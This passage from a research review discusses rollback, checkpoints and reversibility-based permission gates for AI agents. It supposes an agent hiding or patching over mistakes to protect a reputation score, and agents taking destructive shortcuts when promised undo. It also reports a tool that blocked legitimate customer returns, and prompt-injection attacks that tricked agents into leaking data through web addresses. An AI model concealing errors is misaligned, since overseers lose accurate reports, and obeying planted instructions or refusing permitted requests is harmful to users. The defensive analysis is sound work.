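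The rewind feature also restores only files inside the project folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. An agent that rewinds could therefore repeat an outside action, as in the duplicate payments, unless its note includes a warning against this.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback tool with more supervision. When an agent calls the tool, a separate model decides whether to go back. This model also checks the agent's work from time to time, in case the agent hasn't noticed that it is failing. If the model decides on a rollback, the system narrows down where the problem began and then looks for the latest checkpoint without it, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible. This automates the user's search for the "last good checkpoint", although a model can also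 misjudge which checkpoints are good.

The system stores what the agent has learned separately from the checkpoint, but leaves out claims about the current state. If the agent finds a key and then rolls back to a point before it found the key, the stored notes may include where the key is but not that the agent has it. This addresses a common source of false beliefs about recovery, where an agent assumes that something true before a rollback is still true afterward.

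Across three sets of long tasks, the system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also proved that their method's best possible success rate is at least as high as that of the simpler methods it includes as special cases. The proof assumes the best possible decisions, which a real model may not make.

They define the system's goal as maximising

E[R(s_T, y_T)], subject to N_agent ≤ B_agent and N_rb ≤ B_rb.

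Here, R scores the final state s_T against the correct result y_T, and E is the average over many runs. The two limits restrict the number of calls to the agent and the number of rollbacks. This goal doesn't count harm along the way, so an agent that leaked a password, rolled back and then finished the task would get the full score.

To include harm, researchers could instead maximise

E[R(s_T, y_T) − λH],

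where H is the loss that remains after any rollback and λ sets how much that loss matters compared with finishing the task. Leaving out H would be especially risky if developers trained models on such tasks, because the models could learn that destructive steps cost nothing as long as the final files are correct. Yu and colleagues don't train the agent's model, so their experiment doesn't create this problem.

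### Testing whether undo makes agents bolder

Neither experiment shows whether agents take more risk when they know they can go back. Higher success could come from bolder exploration, better recovery after ordinary mistakes, or both. To separate these, researchers would have to compare what agents do before their first rollback.

A single sentence in the instructions might change an agent's behaviour. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, the pass rate on the execution test rose from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 16% to 69% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If safety guidelines can make agents this much more careful, telling them that their actions are easy to undo might make them less careful. Newer models may respond differently to either kind of instruction.

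Researchers could test this by giving the same agent one of three instructions:

1. The first doesn't mention undo.
2. The second accurately describes which actions a checkpoint can restore.
3. The third promises, as some makers' advertising does, that the user can undo any mistake.

Each task would offer a quick but destructive shortcut and a slower, safe route. In half the tasks, the shortcut would damage files the checkpoint could restore. In the other half, it would damage a simulated outside service that the checkpoint didn't cover. If agents with the third instruction took more shortcuts in the tasks involving the outside service, a false belief about recovery would be causing harm. If agents with the accurate description took more shortcuts only where the checkpoint applied, they would be using rollback sensibly.

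As in the proposed experiment with developers, the researchers should also measure the loss left after restoration. If 5% of agents took the shortcut when undo wasn't mentioned and 10% took it when promised undo, about 435 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The runs would need to cover many tasks, since repeating one task hundreds of times would mostly show how the agent handles that task. This test would be easier to control than one with people, because researchers can start the same model from the same saved state each time and change only the sentence about undo.

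## How can permissions be tied to recovery that has been shown to work?

An operator can set sensible permissions before anyone runs these experiments. They can decide separately for each kind of action and let the agent act alone only where a test has shown that recovery works, rather than letting it do more just because it comes with an undo feature.

Waghmare and Sufi built part of this approach into software. A classifier sorts each of an agent's proposed actions into one of their five classes, and a gate applies the permission for that class.

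| Class | What recovery involves | Default permission |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
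| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, passwords and availability also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can restore or offset the effect | Never act alone |

A person can still authorise an R4 action. If an action has several effects, the most serious one determines its class, and any tool the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. The software's default settings are simpler than the table. The gate asks for approval before any R2, R3 or R4 action and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the agent's existing permission settings.

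Deciding permissions by action rather than by task avoids the easy mistake of judging a task safe because most of its tools are reversible. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. The ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them, so an agent with nine such tools and one that sends email has a ratio of 0.9 even if it sends email at every other step.

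### A price change and a deleted table

Suppose that the shop's agent wants to change a draft price file that the website doesn't use yet. The request would go through these steps:

1. The classifier looks up the editing tool. Without a saved copy of the file, an edit counts as R4.
2. If the agent has asked only for a preview of the edit, the class falls to R0 and the preview goes ahead.
3. For a real edit, the classifier checks whether the operator has declared what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it.
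4. The shop's software saves the file and confirms that it has done so. Only then does the edit become R1, so the agent can make it and notify the developer.
5. If the software can't save the file, the edit stays at R4 and doesn't run.

The copy must be made before the edit, because a copy made afterward would contain the mistake. Requiring confirmation that the copy was saved also guards against checkpoints that fail silently, as Tabnine's can when Git is missing. The log must record which copy belongs to which edit so that someone can find the right one later.

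Deleting the orders table is harder to justify. Waghmare and Sufi's tool registry lists the SQLite tool that changes data as R4. The operator could save a snapshot first and declare a lower class, but the deletion would still be R3 at best if only an administrator could restore the table, or if the shop couldn't take orders without it. A person would then have to approve it each time. If the agent deleted the same table on a private database branch, neither problem would arise, and the deletion could qualify as R1.

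A saved copy lowers the class only of changes to what it contains. A copy of the price file doesn't lower the class of a payment, a change to another file or an automatic process that the edit sets off, and no declaration can lower the class of a disclosure. Rules that lower a class also have to be narrow. A rule covering every database request that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, would be too broad, because such a request may still call a function that changes something.

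The classifier, which neither makes nor restores the copy, checks only that the operator has declared a recovery method and that other software has confirmed the copy. The operator still has to find out whether the method works.

### How reliable are the labels?

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It lists 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. Of the 203 tools that change something (R1 to R4), only 15% are labeled restorable (R1).

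Makers of MCP tools can already attach hints about whether a tool only reads, can destroy something, or deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and for 118 of them the result differed from the registry's class. Some of the differences were unavoidable, because the hints can't express compensation and so never produce R2.

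The differences between the hints and the registry would have changed the permission for 61 tools. Under the hints, an agent could have used 20 tools without the approval that the registry required, including ten that had a read-only hint but are listed in the registry as irreversible. For the other 41 tools, the hints required approval and the registry didn't.

Nobody has established which labels are right. The registry's labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches. These ratings matched the registry's for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. The review supported R1, the only class that lets an agent change things without asking, less than any other class. The sample included all 31 R1 tools, and Sufi kept one in R1 and moved the other 30 to classes that require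 approval.

Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where the operator uses the tool, so an operator should test an R1 label from someone else's registry before relying on it.

### What would the gate have caught?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs from two public test sets, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did simulated office and customer-service work. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read, such as a message or a web page. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action that carried it out in 29 of them. For each rule they compared, they measured how many of those 29 actions it would have paused for approval and how often it would have interrupted the 1,209 runs without an attack.

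| Rule for asking | Attack actions paused (of 29) | Prompts in runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, with web reading as a possible leak | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with saved copies of files | 29 | 1,903 |
| By class, with web reading as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate paused all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the simple rule of asking before every change, but it used nine more prompts. It caught those 11 because of how it treats web reading. To fetch a page, an agent sends a web address, and an attacker can trick it into including private data in that address. Once the agent has read data in a session, the gate therefore asks before letting it contact an unapproved address. Without this rule, the classes caught the same 18 actions as the simple rule and used only four fewer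 prompts. Adding the web rule to the simple rule might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test that.

The gate also didn't reduce the burden of approval. In runs without an attack, it would have interrupted about 22% of the agent's tool calls, and only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. Saving copies of files, the part of the scheme closest to a checkpoint, removed one prompt out of 1,904. But these were mostly customer-service tasks, with few file changes to save. A programming agent edits files constantly, so saved copies could remove many more of its prompts.

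No people took part in the replay, so it shows when the gate would have prompted users for approval but not how they would have responded. If users had refused only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would have stopped about four of the 29 attacks.

### Searching for a way back in advance

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system. Before each action the agent takes, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, using rules that a person has written for each tool and the current state of the database. Each reversing step gets a score between 0 and 1.

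| What the rules state about the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly undoes it | w |
| It can be reversed if a certain condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets it, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It sends something outside the system | 0 |

w is the rule-writer's confidence in the rule. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR rejects the action if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80. For example, if w is 0.9 and cancelling a booking carries a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the agent may proceed. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.72 and POLAR rejects the action.

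A score of 0.81 combines someone's confidence in a rule with a judgement about how much loss matters, so it doesn't mean that recovery works 81% of the time. POLAR never runs the reversing actions to see whether they work, and Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis, not proof.

Tests of POLAR on τ²-bench covered six models and three kinds of customer service, with 150 attempted runs for each of the 18 combinations. The average task score rose in eight combinations. The clearest gains were in airline service, where four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, five of the six models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there because they had outside effects, although customers can have good reasons to ask for them.

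Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding a way to recover. When the researchers removed every rule except those for exact inverses, POLAR blocked nearly every change to a booking, because no airline tool exactly undoes another. The tested model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full system. A weak agent may do better when it changes fewer bookings. Nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked actions would have done harm, so the results don't show whether POLAR made the agents safer. The two strongest models did worse with POLAR in both airline and retail service, and today's leading agents are stronger than those models.

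### What official guidance asks for

Two pieces of official guidance from May 2026 use reversibility to decide when a person should approve an agent's action. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the first on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In that guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

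The second comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's regulator of information technology and media. The framework lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions that may need approval. It also says a change can be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

Neither document sets a standard of proof for calling an action reversible. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want organisations to test their procedures for recovering from a hijacked agent, but don't ask them to complete a successful restore before relaxing approval requirements. IMDA recommends testing whether agents complete tasks, follow policies, use tools correctly and cope with errors, but its list doesn't include restoring what they change.

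In one of IMDA's examples, Dayos, a business-software company, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The framework states that errors in this group cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3, where a person has to approve each one. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person will still know whatever they read in the meantime.

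### Keeping the means of recovery out of reach

Protecting backups is probably the most valuable step, because it helps with the largest losses. An agent's credentials shouldn't let it delete backups, change how long the system keeps them or turn them off. In the earlier example of shared access, this would raise the chance of recovery from about 93% to 98%. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. Backups should have at least the same protection, though it doesn't keep them up to date.

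Delayed deletion can save data written after the last backup. Railway's 48-hour delay protects volumes but not the tables inside them. To protect tables, an operator can have the agent rename a table instead of deleting it, then have a scheduled job that the agent can't control delete it a week later. Any program that still needs the table will fail while the data can still be recovered. The delay doesn't help with bad edits or disclosures, and it may be unsuitable for personal data that a company has to erase quickly.

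An operator can also give an agent the means to remedy an action along with permission to take it. Bhatia and Neuman propose that a digital token that lets an agent do something consequential should also carry the authority and instructions to compensate for it. PocketOS's token, by contrast, could delete a volume, but only Railway could restore the data. Authority to restore data needn't include authority to delete backups, so the two measures are compatible. The proposal is untested, and Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that such tokens are difficult to cancel or update once several agents hold copies.

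### How many test restores are enough?

Rehearsing a restore is the most direct way to show that recovery works, but one success is weak evidence. If recovery works with probability r, the chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. To be 95% confident that r is above some level r₀, an operator needs enough successes in a row that r₀ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Restores needed without a failure |
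|---|---|
| 75% | 11 |
| 94% | about 50 |
| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.94% | about 5,000 |

In the earlier worked example, a user could drop a $5 review once recovery worked about 94% of the time. Automatic nightly restores could demonstrate that in about seven weeks if none failed, or in about 80 nights if one did. When a mistake could cost $1 million, recovery had to work more than 99.94% of the time, which would take over 13 years of nightly tests to demonstrate. Test restores can't realistically justify dropping review when the stakes are that high.

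Even these numbers are optimistic, because they depend on each restore being an independent test of the failures that matter. Fifty restores of the same database by the same script mostly show that the script works. A good rehearsal would imitate different mistakes, such as a dropped table, a few altered rows or a deleted volume, and use the credentials of whoever would have to do the real restore. It should also record how long the restore takes and whether later work survives. A rehearsal can't show whether anyone would notice a real mistake in time. Its result also goes out of date when the database, the permissions or the host's rules change, so an operator could let an R1 permission expire unless a recent restore has succeeded.

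### Showing what undo won't cover

An approval prompt could state whether the available checkpoint covers the proposed action. For the shop's email, it might read, "Restoring the checkpoint will not recall this message." This would help users who wrongly think one restore button undoes everything. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy already does something similar by explaining complex commands and their side effects in plain language.

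Bhatia and Neuman propose a summary for when a task stops partway, listing what the agent completed, what the system undid, what is still pending and what cannot be undone. If stopping would cause a permanent loss, such as a forfeited deposit, the user should see the summary before the task stops and choose which loss to accept. An ordinary log has the same facts but is written for investigators, who have more time than the user.

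These displays are useful only if people read them and the labels are right. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so many users may also miss a line about checkpoints. A false "restorable" label could be worse than none, because it would give users a specific reason to be less careful. The prompt should show when nobody has tested recovery.

### Should a rollback count against the agent?

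Displays and rehearsals do little to reduce moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman propose to reduce it by permanently lowering an agent's reputation score after every rollback it causes, even if the system restored everything. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses even though nobody was hurt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend trust scores for agents, but would lower the scores after unusual behaviour, not specifically after rollbacks.

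The right penalty depends on how much of the cost the developer avoids. In the earlier example, the developer paid only $2 of the $10 that a wrong action cost, and so did best with a confidence requirement of 50% instead of 90%. A penalty equivalent to $8 for the developer would raise the requirement to 90%. A penalty equivalent to $98 would raise it to 99%, the level that made sense without any recovery, so users would lose the benefit of rollback.

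The penalty could also discourage useful rollbacks. If restoring costs $50 and the mark on the agent's record costs another $200, a developer who bears both costs has no reason to roll back a mistake that does less than $250 of damage. An agent trained to protect its score might hide a mistake or patch over it. Aviation deals with this problem partly by protecting people who report errors. In the United States, pilots who report their own unintentional errors can get confidentiality and some protection from penalties.

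Many rollbacks have causes other than carelessness. A user may change their mind, or ask an agent to try two designs and keep one. Agents with harder work will also need more rollbacks, so a raw count would favour those with easy tasks.

Penalising harmful mistakes would be better than penalising rollbacks. An agent could receive a small penalty if it reports and reverses its own error, and a much larger one if somebody else discovers the error. Rollbacks during planned experiments, or after the user changes the instructions, shouldn't count. This takes more work than counting rollbacks, because someone has to decide what caused each one. The developer shouldn't be the only judge. Bhatia and Neuman haven't tested their proposal, so it isn't clear whether even a well-designed penalty would make developers more careful.
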